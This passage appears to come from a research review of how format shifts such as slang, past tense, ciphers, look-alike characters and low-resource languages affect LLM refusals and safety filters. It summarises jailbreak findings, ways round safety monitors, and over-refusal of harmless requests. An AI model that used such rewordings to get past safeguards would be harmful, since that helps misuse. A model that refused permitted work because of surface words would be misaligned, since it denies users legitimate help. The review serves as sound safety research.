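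| Mistral 7B | 67% | −13 | −11 | 0 | +16 | +2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | −11 | 0 | +12 | +8 | +1 |

With 440 requests, a change of two or three points could be chance. Slang and dialect clearly affected GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B but made little difference to some other models, and Mistral complied less often when requests were in slang. Misspellings, which change the meaning least, mostly had small effects. If safety training generally depended on the exact spelling of English words, misspellings should have had larger effects.

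Technical terms were the only style in the table that raised compliance in every model. This could suggest shallow values, because specialist vocabulary replaces everyday words that often appear in refused requests. But specialist vocabulary also makes the writer sound like a professional. The SORRY-Bench list includes requests for legal advice, which most models answer anyway, and someone who writes like a lawyer may have a better claim to a detailed reply.

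Xie and colleagues also added persuasive arguments to the requests, which raised GPT-4o's compliance by 52 to 65 points. Adding an argument isn't a format shift, because it gives the model new reasons to comply, so averaging this result with the results for slang would be a mistake.

*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) replaced single words in harmful prompts that Qwen3.5 models had refused. This removed the refusal in about 20% of cases for the 2-billion-parameter model and 8% for the 27-billion-parameter model. The larger model therefore depended less on particular words on these prompts, but on a second set of prompts the effect was no smaller in the larger models.

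The same experiment shows that a lost refusal isn't always a safety failure, which a study that counted only refusals would have missed. For the 27-billion-parameter model, refusals fell by 7.6 points after the substitution, but harmful replies rose by only 0.4 points. Either the new word made the request milder or the model answered it safely.

### Requests in the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, reported one of the largest effects of any simple rewording. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn 100 harmful requests into questions about how people did the same thing in the past. They tried each request up to twenty times and counted a success if any attempt produced a harmful answer. The success rate rose from 1% to 88% for GPT-4o, from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 0% to 27% for Llama 3 8B.

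Allowing twenty attempts inflates these figures. If a model answered a request only 10% of the time, the chance of at least one answer in twenty independent attempts would still be

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

GPT-4o's rate on a single attempt was 57%. This is a fairer figure to compare with the 1% for direct requests, and it is still very high.

The measured success rate also depends on the judge. GPT-4 graded 88% of the requests to GPT-4o as successes, while Llama 3 70B graded 65% as successes, so many answers were evidently borderline.

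#### Did the request change?

"Write a guide to baking bread" asks for instructions. "How did people bake bread?" could be a history question, and a good answer might describe communal ovens without giving a usable recipe. If a model answers the second kind of question more freely when the subject is dangerous, it may be responding to the fact that historians, novelists and students ask such questions, rather than to the grammar.

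When Andriushchenko and Flammarion put the requests in the future tense instead of the past, the attack success rate was 61% for GPT-4o and only 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They suggest two possible reasons why the past tense works better. Safety data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, which would leave a gap in the training data for the past tense. Or models may treat questions about history as more benign, which would be a response to meaning.

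However, a history question doesn't justify a detailed set of instructions. The judges graded each answer by whether it served the original harmful request, so a general historical account should not have counted as a success. Where the judges were right, GPT-4o provided material it would have withheld if asked directly. A model with deep values could have answered the history question and left out the dangerous details.

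OpenAI's first reasoning models sometimes came closer to that. The measured rate for o1-preview was 78%, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that many of its answers were less specific and less useful to an attacker. The model's summarised reasoning often acknowledged that the request might be harmful, then treated the historical framing as a reason to answer. This looks more like poor judgement about what the framing permits than a failure to recognise the subject.

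They also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense requests, using half of the 100 requests for training and half for testing. When refusals made up 2% of the training examples, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%, while refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 6%. At 5%, the attack's success rate fell to zero, but the model refused 22% of the harmless requests. So the gap is easy to close with examples, as mismatched generalization would predict, but the rise in over-refusal suggests that the model partly learned to refuse more requests in general.

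The past-tense results are therefore evidence of a real safety failure in 2024 models, but weaker evidence that the failure was shallow. A cleaner test would change the tense while keeping the user's purpose fixed, for example by having the user say in both versions that they want instructions to follow.

### Tone and typing errors in medical messages

Medical advice is a better subject for checking whether a change of style preserved the meaning, because doctors can read both versions. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) studied how changes that carry no clinical information affect a model's treatment recommendations. Typing errors, extra white space, missing gender markers and uncertain, dramatic or informal language could make the recommendations less accurate, according to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical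 treatments*. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that models changed their recommendations more than clinicians did when the patient's gender or the style of the message changed.

The largest and newest of these comparisons, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), collected 7,356 judgements from ten physicians and about 226,000 answers from five models. Each case needed three yes-or-no decisions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to see someone in person, and whether they needed a test or referral. The experimenters changed or removed the patient's gender, or made the message sound more colourful or more uncertain. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

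GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on the original messages (91.7% against 90.5%). When the tone became more colourful, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 points and Qwen2.5 32B's fell by 16.

A colourful rewrite might have made the symptoms sound worse, which would justify a different recommendation. To allow for this, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. The table gives the average change in accuracy across all four rewrites.

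| Who decided | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −14.2 |

The physicians appear stable here largely because the analysis kept only the cases where their majority decision didn't change. The models' losses are more informative, since two of the models often changed their advice when the doctors, as a group, saw no reason to. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged yes-or-no decision doesn't prove that two messages are clinically equivalent, but this is a much stronger check than asking a language model to preserve the meaning and assuming that it did.

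None of the refusal experiments above has a comparable control. Native speakers checked that the *SpeechJBB* requests kept their meaning, but nobody asked whether a sensible person would respond differently to the two versions of a request. This is the main uncertainty for slang, technical language and the past tense.

In the medical results, tone also changed the models' decisions about whether a patient needs a blood test, which have little to do with safety training. So if a model refuses less often when a request contains slang, the cause may be a general sensitivity to style that affects most of its judgements. To attribute the change to safety training in particular, an experimenter would need to show that the same rewording affects refusals more than the model's other decisions.

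## Telling refusal apart from failure to understand

A model may fail to give a harmful answer because it refused or because it didn't understand the request. The second reason is rare enough to ignore when the request is written in plain English, but after a format shift it can account for most of the replies that a study counts as safe.

### Two ways to reach 12%

As with ciphers, the harmful compliance rate after any format shift is roughly the product of understanding and compliance:

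$$h = u \times c$$

Here $h$ is the observed rate, $u$ is the share of harmful requests that the model understands, and $c$ is the share of those that it answers. The model understands a request if it identifies what is being asked for, even if it fails to recognize that the request is harmful. Such failures raise $c$.

Suppose a model answers 12% of harmful requests in each of English, French and Yoruba. It understands every request in English and French, so $u = 1$ and $c = 0.12$ for both, and its safety training has carried over fully to French. In Yoruba it understands only 40% of the requests and answers 30% of those, so $u = 0.4$ and $c = 0.3$. It is two and a half times as likely to comply with a request it understands in Yoruba as in English, but its overall rate is the same because it understands fewer requests. If the developer improved the model's Yoruba and changed nothing else,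 harmful compliance in Yoruba could rise to 30%.

Something close to this happened with GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to a range of models in English and African languages and sorted the replies into harmful answers, refusals and off-target replies. The last two columns of the table leave out the off-target replies, which gives a rough estimate of $c$.

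| Model | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, African languages | Off-target, English | Off-target, African languages | Estimated $c$, English | Estimated $c$, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.9% | 38.1% | 3.8% | 44.1% | 41% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 5.0% | 24.0% | 15% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.4% | 10.8% | 7.3% | 25.8% | 10% | 15% |
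| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 2.4% | 21.9% | 44.0% | 3% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 8.4% | 12.6% | 12% | 9% |
| Grok 4 | 23.1% | 9.0% | 4.8% | 12.3% | 24% | 10% |

GPT-3.5 looks slightly safer in the African languages, but only if off-target replies are counted. Grok 4 still looks much safer in those languages when such replies are excluded, so failure to understand the prompts probably doesn't explain the difference. This fits what Zhang and colleagues found when they checked Grok's MultiJail answers for incomprehension.

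The estimates are rough because an off-target reply doesn't always mean the model failed to understand. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave off-target replies to 21.9% of the English requests, which it surely understood, so some of those replies were probably evasive. The labels are also less reliable outside English. The model judge agreed with native speakers on 80% of sampled Swahili replies but only 57% of sampled Amharic ones. Translators also adapted many of the requests to local settings, so the versions differ in more than language.

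Subject to those cautions, Grok 4.3 gave more harmful answers in Amharic than Grok 3, apparently because it understood more of the requests. On 343 requests set in African contexts, Grok 3 gave harmful answers to 13.1% of the Amharic versions and off-target replies to 50.2%. For Grok 4.3, the figures were 18.4% and 27.4%. The harmful share of on-target replies hardly changed, from 26% to 25%.

### A perfect refusal rate in Hausa

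In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) gave 500 harmful prompts in Hausa to Qwen2.5 7B before training it further. It refused 100% of them, but the judge, a Gemini model, rated 96.2% of these refusals as low in quality and only 0.4% as high.

Most of the recorded refusals probably weren't refusals. The judge could label a reply only safe or unsafe, and every safe reply counted as a refusal. Asked how to steal candles from a shop, the model rambled about the shop and never declined. On 200 harmless prompts, it scored 0.256 out of 1 for helpfulness, with half marks for partial answers. Asked about a Hausa dish made from millet, it replied mostly in Chinese.

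A researcher who counted only explicit refusals would have marked these same replies, including the candle reply, as failures to refuse, much as Ifebi and colleagues did with fluent but irrelevant replies. So garbled text can count as perfect safety or as a safety failure, depending on the study's scoring rule.

Lemofouet and colleagues then trained four versions of the model on Hausa safety data, and all four also had a 100% refusal rate. The refusal rate therefore didn't distinguish a model that had learned to decline in Hausa from one that could barely write it. The best version gave medium- or high-quality replies to 45% of the harmful prompts, but it also refused more harmless prompts than the original model did.

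The study used one small model and one AI judge, and it measured how well the model wrote Hausa, not how well it understood it. The model may understand Hausa better than it writes it, as people often do with a foreign language. A harmful reply requires both abilities, so a low $u$ may mean that the model understood the request but couldn't write an answer.

### Testing comprehension separately

Researchers can also ask a model directly what a request means. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* had models summarise in English the goal of each harmful request. Four small open models identified 99.2% of the goals when the requests were in English. When the requests were in Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole, they identified between 10.0% and 48.4%, depending on the language.

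The main experiment asked the models to use a web page that contained harmful instructions in English. Overall, the small models gave fewer harmful answers when the request was in one of the four lower-resource languages. Failure to understand the requests helps explain this. With copyright requests left out, the harmful rate on requests they understood was about the same, at 67.9% in English and 71.0% in the other languages. On requests they didn't understand, it fell from 63.8% to 53.7%.

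However, 53.7% is a lot of harm for models that had missed the point of the request. The page probably explains it, because a model could pass on the harmful instructions without understanding why the user wanted them. A fuller version of the formula allows for this:

$$h = u\,c + (1-u)\,g$$

The new term $g$ is the fraction of replies that are harmful when the model did not understand the request. It should be near zero when a user asks for instructions that the model has to supply itself. It can be large when the harmful text is already in the prompt or when the harm lies in a single word. In *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026), five models understood Bangla slurs less well than English ones, but they used the slurs in 92.83% of replies in both languages.

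The experimenters who ran the web-page test also classified the replies that weren't harmful. For the small models, genuine refusals made up 70.1% of these replies in English but only 23.3% in Lao. For four commercial models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, the share was at least 65.6% in every language. No person checked these classifications, but they suggest that mistaking a failure to understand for a refusal is a much bigger problem with small models.

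Researchers can limit their analysis to the requests a model understood. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* did this with Gemini, which correctly recovered the content of 70.4% of the partly translated prompts. Keeping only the understood requests changed the estimated effect on refusal from 5.3 points to 4.6 for Spanish and to 6.0 for Chinese. The experimenters use this only as a check on their main result, because the format affects which requests remain. For example, the requests that a model with weak Yoruba understands are probably short and blunt, which are the ones it is most likely to refuse. Keeping only those requests would make $c$ look lower than if the model understood everything.

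A model may also refuse a request it didn't understand. In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that see through a camera worn by the user. They scored refusal separately from whether a model could identify the user's intent and who might get hurt. They warn that a model may refuse without understanding the risk, and they found that models often recognised a harm and helped anyway. A model can also refuse the comprehension test itself, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed to do when asked to decode harmful text in cipher. Counting those replies as incomprehension would make $u$ too low and $c$ too high.

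### Willing but useless answers

Failure to understand can also make a model look less safe than it is. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the finding that GPT-4 answered 43% of harmful requests in Scots Gaelic, but the replies they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. The models they tested are now outdated, but their way of separating willingness from ability is still useful.

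They scored each reply with a formula that gives no credit for willingness alone:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

The first term is 0 if the model refused and 1 if it didn't, and the two measures of quality run from 0 to 1. The resulting score matched human ratings closely, with an average bias of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. Searching replies for refusal phrases overstated their harmfulness by 0.484, because this method gave nonsensical replies the maximum score.

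Souly and colleagues then ran two experiments to measure ability separately from willingness to answer. In the first, they applied 37 attacks, including role play and persuasion as well as unusual encodings and translations, to harmful requests and sent the altered requests to Dolphin, a model whose makers had trained it to undo its safety training. Dolphin was willing to answer almost anything, so a worse answer had to reflect lower ability. In the second, they applied the same attacks to 171 harmless exam questions and gave them to GPT-4o, which had no reason to refuse. In both experiments, the attacks that made ordinary models most willing to answer tended to make the answers worse.

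This was reassuring for someone worried about misuse, because a useless answer helps nobody. It is weaker evidence about what safety training taught the model. A model that understood a dangerous request and made a clumsy attempt to help still failed to refuse. The Scots Gaelic dispute is partly about which question a study should answer. Yong and colleagues wanted to know whether GPT-4 would decline, while Souly and colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker would gain anything. A single score that multiplies willingness by quality measures what the attacker would gain, but it can hide whether the model declined.

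#### The loss of quality shrinks

That reassurance has since weakened. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy five Claude models lost on scientific multiple-choice questions when the questions were placed inside various attacks, most of which used a cipher. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 30–40% of its normal accuracy, depending on the set of questions. Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum reasoning setting, lost 0–25%.

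The main reason seems to be that stronger models decode better. In the transcripts Zhu and colleagues examined, models that decoded more of the text also answered more questions correctly. Some loss remained on questions needing several steps of reasoning, and in a preliminary test on a longer task, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals still lost 40%. The multiple-choice figures could understate the damage, since a model that understood nothing would get some questions right by guessing. But newer models will probably lose less than Opus 4.6 did. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to count on this loss when arguing that a model is safe.

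Older results that depended on models not understanding the requests therefore shouldn't reassure anyone about current models. GPT-3.5 answered few harmful requests in Base64 because it couldn't read them, and a model that can read them needs to refuse them. As $u$ approaches 1, the harmful compliance rate approaches $c$, which helps researchers because a test on a leading model then measures more directly how the model behaves when it understands. This doesn't yet hold for every language, since Claude Sonnet 5 still gave off-target replies to a quarter of the requests in African languages.

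### Separate filters

Some refusals don't come from the model at all. Many companies run separate filters that check the user's message before it reaches the model, or check the answer before it reaches the user. If a filter blocks a share $b$ of harmful requests, then the rate that an outsider sees is roughly

$$h = (1-b) \times u \times c$$

with $u$ and $c$ measured on the requests that get through. Suppose a model understands both English and Swahili fully and answers 10% of harmful requests in each. If a filter blocks 80% of the English requests and none of the Swahili ones, the observed rates are 2% and 10%. The fivefold gap comes entirely from the filter.

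This worry is realistic because filters also have language gaps. Microsoft says it trained and tested the main text filters on its Azure platform in eight languages, which include English, Spanish and Chinese but no African languages. It says quality may vary in other languages.

Filters can account for much of what looks like refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, of 7,664 prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, a filter blocked 794 and the model itself refused 790. Of the blocked prompts, 517 came from sets externally labelled harmless. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no such blocks, so comparing the two models' total refusal rates would partly mean comparing their filters.

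The wording of a prompt can also affect whether a filter blocks it. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a test of puzzle solving, a filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, and only 14 got through. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on those 14. Claude Opus 5 rejected all 120 puzzles written in a formal style but accepted some written in prose. A researcher who mistook such blocks for the model's own decisions could easily conclude that the model's values depend on style.

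Studies differ in how they count requests blocked by a separate filter. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) recorded a block by Azure's filter as a refusal by o4-mini, an OpenAI model. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found filters at all four companies it covered and counted their blocks separately from the models' refusals. *BioDisclose* (2026) counts blocks as safe in its main results, because they protect the public just as well as refusals, and then repeats the analysis without them. The second analysis is the relevant one for studying the model's values, but it is imperfect because a filter probably removes the most blatant requests and leaves the model with the subtle ones.

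The technical data returned with a reply often shows whether it was blocked, but the labels can mislead. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the company's API gives "refusal" as the stop reason when a separate classifier intervenes. Counting those labels as the model's own refusals would measure the classifier's behavior instead of the model's.

Researchers can avoid the problem by running an open model on their own computers, but many use a hosting company instead. In *Code as a Weapon* (2026), a host appears to have rejected 123 prompts before they reached OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The model was being used as a judge, so the scoring lacks 123 of its verdicts.

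## What happens to harmless requests

If surface features such as alarming English words trigger a model's refusals, a format shift that removes them should make the model refuse fewer harmless requests as well as fewer harmful ones. If an evaluation tests only harmful requests, a model that refuses every request in an unfamiliar format will look deeply aligned.

### XSTest and lexical overfitting

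Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). They then made 200 harmful counterparts by changing as few words as possible, for example replacing the process with a person. The models they tested are no longer current. Some ran with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation.

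| Model | Harmless, fully refused | Harmless, partly refused | Harmful, fully refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |

Röttger and colleagues attribute refusals of harmless requests to *lexical overfitting*, in which a model learns to refuse when it meets certain words, whatever they mean in context. They suspect that words like "killing" appeared mostly in harmful requests in Llama 2's safety data. Partial refusals are good evidence of overfitting. When asked about killing time at an airport, Llama 2 declined to suggest anything harmful and then listed pleasant ways to pass the time, which shows that it understood the phrase even though the word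 set off a refusal.

Some refusals of harmless requests have a different cause. Most of the questions GPT-4 fully refused were about the personal details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. A rule against giving out personal details depends on what a request means, even if the model applies it too broadly.

### How training data creates shortcuts

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested whether the form of the refusals in safety data causes lexical overfitting. They trained pretrained models with no safety training on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests with refusals. A typical refusal has a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a rationale that explains the problem. They kept the requests and the content of the rationales fixed and varied the rest. The table gives the share of requests that two of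 the models then answered. The harmful requests in the table came from two lists, so each cell for harmful requests gives two rates.

| Refusals in the training data | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless (XSTest) | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful | Mistral 7B, harmless (XSTest) | Mistral 7B, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 39% | 2%, 2% | 49% | 1%, 0% |
| Statement only | 48% | 3%, 2% | 56% | 5%, 1% |
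| Rationale only | 71% | 2%, 6% | 75% | 4%, 6% |
| Rationale that names the requested act | 80% | 4%, 5% | 83% | 6%, 8% |

Removing the stock statement greatly reduced over-refusal but led to a few more harmful answers. The statement's wording was only part of the problem, because Llama still answered only 44% of the harmless questions when Kim and Kim replaced it with "Thank you for asking!" With fifteen different refusal statements instead of one, it answered 55%. So a fixed opening, even a friendly one, seems to encourage a model to rely on superficial cues.

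They also attached the statement only to refusals of requests that contained one chosen keyword. When the keyword was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that Llama answered fell from 88% to 72%, while its answers to "drug", "kill" and "steal" questions hardly changed. All five keywords they tried showed a drop of this kind. The effect wasn't entirely specific to the keyword, since the share of harmless "money" questions answered fell from 60% to 42% or lower whichever keyword they chose. But because the models differed only in their training data, this is unusually direct evidence that training can tie refusal to a word. The models were small and the safety data tiny, so the size of the effect may differ in a commercial model.

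Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found other shortcuts in filters that are separate from the model. Karne wrote indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests. Gemma 4 31B answered 340 of the indirect versions at least once in eight attempts, but only 12 of the blunt ones. The filters also flagged fewer requests when the wording was softer.

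Karne then trained one filter, Qwen3Guard, on different mixtures of data. The table's second column shows the share of indirect harmful requests it caught, counting only those Gemma would have answered. The other columns show its false alarms.

| Extra training data | Harmful requests caught | False alarms, indirect harmless requests | False alarms, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
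| Harmful requests in their original wording, ordinary harmless requests | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| The same, plus harmless requests from OR-Bench | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings, ordinary harmless requests | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests from OR-Bench | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% |

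The filter learned a slightly wrong rule from each mixture of training examples. It treated alarming words as a sign of harm when only the harmful examples contained them. It did the same with indirect wording, and adding harmless examples that were worded indirectly fixed this.

The OR-Bench requests are harmless but look dangerous, so they were supposed to reduce false alarms. But they are also mostly indirect, so the filter learned to treat indirect requests on dangerous subjects as safe. In the third row, this reduced false alarms on XSTest but made the filter almost useless. The last row doesn't show the damage, which appeared on other benchmarks, where the filter went from catching 36% of harmful requests with persuasive framing to catching under 4%. The remedy that worked best on XSTest was to add harmless requests containing alarming words, in all three wordings, and to penalise the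 filter for changing its scores on harmless text. This halved the false alarms to 4.8%.

These were filters rather than chat models, but a developer who tries to fix a chat model's over-refusal by training it on hard harmless examples could easily make the same mistake, and a better XSTest score wouldn't reveal it.

### The mirror test with an encoding

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang and colleagues also ran their look-alike character test with Unicode's mathematical bold letters. Llama, Qwen and Tülu could read them perfectly, but Mistral couldn't read them at all.

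| Model | Harmful refused, plain | Harmless refused, plain | Harmful refused, bold | Harmless refused, bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 86% | 9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 44% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 59% | 41% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Qwen behaved much as a model with deep safety training would. Tülu refused fewer harmful and harmless requests, as expected if the new format removed the words that trigger its refusals. Llama refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones, which suggests that it was worse at recognising harm. Mistral refused all the requests because it couldn't read them.

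With 100 requests per cell, the drop in Tülu's refusals of harmless requests from 16% to 6% could partly be chance. The bold requests also came with an announcement of the encoding, but this is unlikely to explain the drop, because a similar announcement around plain text raised refusals to 46%. The experiment measured only refusals, not harmful answers.

### Harmless requests in other languages

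Translation is a less clean mirror test because it can change whether a harmless request looks dangerous. In English, people "blow up" both balloons and buildings, but Spanish uses a verb meaning "inflate" for balloons, so a good Spanish translation of a question about blowing up a balloon has no alarming verb. Other alarming words have close equivalents in many languages, and a model may have learned to react to those equivalents too.

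Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured how much safety training reduces a model's usefulness in different languages. They took four open models and compared each with a version whose refusal direction someone had erased from its weights. Both versions answered 300 harmless but sensitive-looking requests, from XSTest and OR-Bench, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini then judged which answer was more helpful. The *safety cost* in language $L$ is the rate at which the version without refusals won, with ties counting as half:

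$$\text{Cost}_L = P(\text{version without refusals wins} \mid L)$$

| Model | Cost in English | Average change in the other languages | Hard harmless requests refused, English | Hard harmless requests refused, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5% | +19.3 points | 22% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | +10.9 points | 12% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1% | +0.6 points | 10% | 12% |
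| Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | −10.3 points | 17% (reasoning on) | 14% (reasoning on) |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety behaviour consistently interferes more with harmless requests in other languages than in English, but only two of the four models clearly support this. Qwen3 shows the opposite pattern, which they attribute to its safety behaviour failing to activate outside English. The evidence for that explanation is weak, because Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 6.7% of MultiJail's English prompts and to between 3.5% and 10.2% in the other languages, with only Korean noticeably worse than English.

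The cost is also harder to interpret than its name suggests. A cost of 50% means a tie, so Gemma's safety-trained version still won more often than it lost in every language. Erasing the refusal direction lowered Gemma's average score on general tests by about four points, so it may have damaged the model slightly. That damage probably doesn't explain most of the gap between languages, because on ordinary instructions that shouldn't trigger any caution, the gap shrank to 6.2 points for Gemma and vanished for Qwen2.5.

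On the hard part of OR-Bench, Gemma refused 22% of requests in English and 53% in Vietnamese. Some refusals are justified, since Neuwinger and colleagues' model judge rated about 20% of OR-Bench prompts as harmful. That could account for Gemma's rate in English, but not for the extra refusals in Vietnamese. On MultiJail, Gemma was about as safe in the other languages as in English. If English trigger words caused its refusals, it should have refused fewer harmless requests in translation. Its behaviour fits better with the explanation that it recognises harm less well in other languages but is cautious enough that it rarely gives harmful answers.

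Akinode and colleagues found that models often refused around half of a set of harmless requests in African languages, with no clear difference from English. They suspect that the models reacted to alarming words. If so, the models must have learned equivalents of those words in several languages, so equal refusal rates across languages don't prove that refusal depends on the meaning of a whole request. However, rates do vary between some well-resourced languages. When asked to rewrite hateful text politely, older models wrongly refused far more often in Spanish than in Chinese, and *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the length of the text didn't explain the difference.

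Models rarely refuse ordinary questions. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of them and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The highest refusal rate in any language was 2%, for GPT-4o in Zulu.

### When caution is reasonable

Refusing more requests in an unfamiliar format may be good judgement. Röttger and colleagues argue that developers can reasonably tolerate some over-refusal if it makes a model much safer, because a needless refusal makes the model less useful but doesn't obviously cause harm. Few people have an innocent reason to write in look-alike characters. Zhang and colleagues take no position on whether a model should refuse such messages.

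A simple model shows when this argument works. Let $p$ be the chance that a request is harmful, $H$ the damage from answering a harmful request, and $B$ the loss from refusing a harmless one. Refusing is better when

$$pH > (1-p)B, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{B}{B+H}$$

Suppose $H$ is twenty times $B$, so the model should refuse when $p$ is above about 4.8%. A borderline chemistry question in plain English might have a 1% chance of being harmful, so the model should answer. If harmful requests are ten times as likely as harmless ones to arrive in look-alike characters, the same question in that format has a 9.2% chance of being harmful, and the model should refuse. But most people who write in Yoruba do so because they speak it, so the language is almost no evidence of their intentions. The chance stays near 1%, and the model should answer.

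Caution can be effective against formats that attackers favour. Neuwinger and colleagues placed harmless and harmful requests inside prompts from known attacks. Qwen3.5-27B refused 31% of the harmless requests, compared with 3.5% without the attack prompts, and answered under 0.1% of the harmful ones. Apertus 8B refused only 5% of the harmless requests but answered 32% of the harmful ones.

Even so, a cautious model that can read a request should take its content into account. Llama could mostly read look-alike characters, yet it refused harmful and harmless requests written in them equally often, so the format affected its refusals more than the content did. That may be acceptable as a security policy, but it isn't evidence that the model's refusals depend on meaning.

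A model can also become less cautious with little loss of safety. Tülu's training included harmless examples chosen to reduce over-refusal, and its developers published versions of the model from successive stages. Between the first stage and the last, its refusal rate for requests in look-alike characters fell from 79% to 48% when the requests were harmless, but only from 99% to 94% when they were harmful. If answering a harmful request is again counted as twenty times as bad as needlessly refusing a harmless one, the last version is better as long as fewer than about 24% of such messages are harmful.

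A model may also be unsure what a request means, as often happens in low-resource languages. In that case, telling the user what was unclear and asking them to rephrase is better than refusing.

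## Moral judgements and stated values across languages and wordings

Refusals show only part of what a model values, because most moral questions don't warrant a refusal. If someone asks whether it was wrong to read a partner's messages, a model can reasonably say yes or no. Researchers can ask a model the same question in several languages and wordings and check whether its answer changes. Large models were fairly consistent by 2024. Current ones almost always give the same answer in clear cases, and the remaining differences are easy to misinterpret.

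### How consistent the answers are

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) used 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, from Thanksgiving to euthanasia, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They compared a model's answers across paraphrases, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and translations. They measured how far the probabilities of a model's answers moved between versions, where zero means no change and about 0.46 means a complete switch between support and opposition.

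The larger models were about as consistent as people. Across related questions on one topic, Llama 3 70B had an average inconsistency score of 0.19, compared with 0.29 for the human participants. Both were consistent on women's rights and inconsistent on euthanasia. These results are now dated, and the scoring favoured the models. People had to choose one answer, so any wavering counted as a full switch, while a model whose support moved from 55% to 45% was scored as almost unchanged. The participants also answered only in English, so there is no human figure for consistency across translations.

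The scoring may also explain why pretrained models looked more consistent than their chat versions. A model that had no preference and gave every option the same probability every time would get a perfect score.

Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, avoided machine translation by using questions from the European Values Study, which human translators had already translated into eight languages. They asked each question in 5,760 versions, varying the language, the order of the answers and trivial formatting. The most consistent of more than thirty open models, Llama 3.1 70B from 2024, gave its most common answer 59% of the time on a five-point scale. Its consistency depended heavily on the question. It nearly always took the same side on whether employers should favour men over women, but it split almost evenly between agreeing, disagreeing and staying neutral on whether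 work should come before leisure. Language-specific answers also appeared only on some questions.

The widest test by number of languages is Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*. In each of 460 scenarios, a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups, which differ in species, sex, fitness, status, age or number. Jin and colleagues machine-translated the scenarios into 107 languages and gave them to 19 models, all now old. They recorded how often a model spared, for example, people over pets, and compared the six resulting shares with those from 40 million human judgements:

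$$\text{MIS} = \lVert p_{\text{human}} - p_{\text{model}} \rVert_2$$

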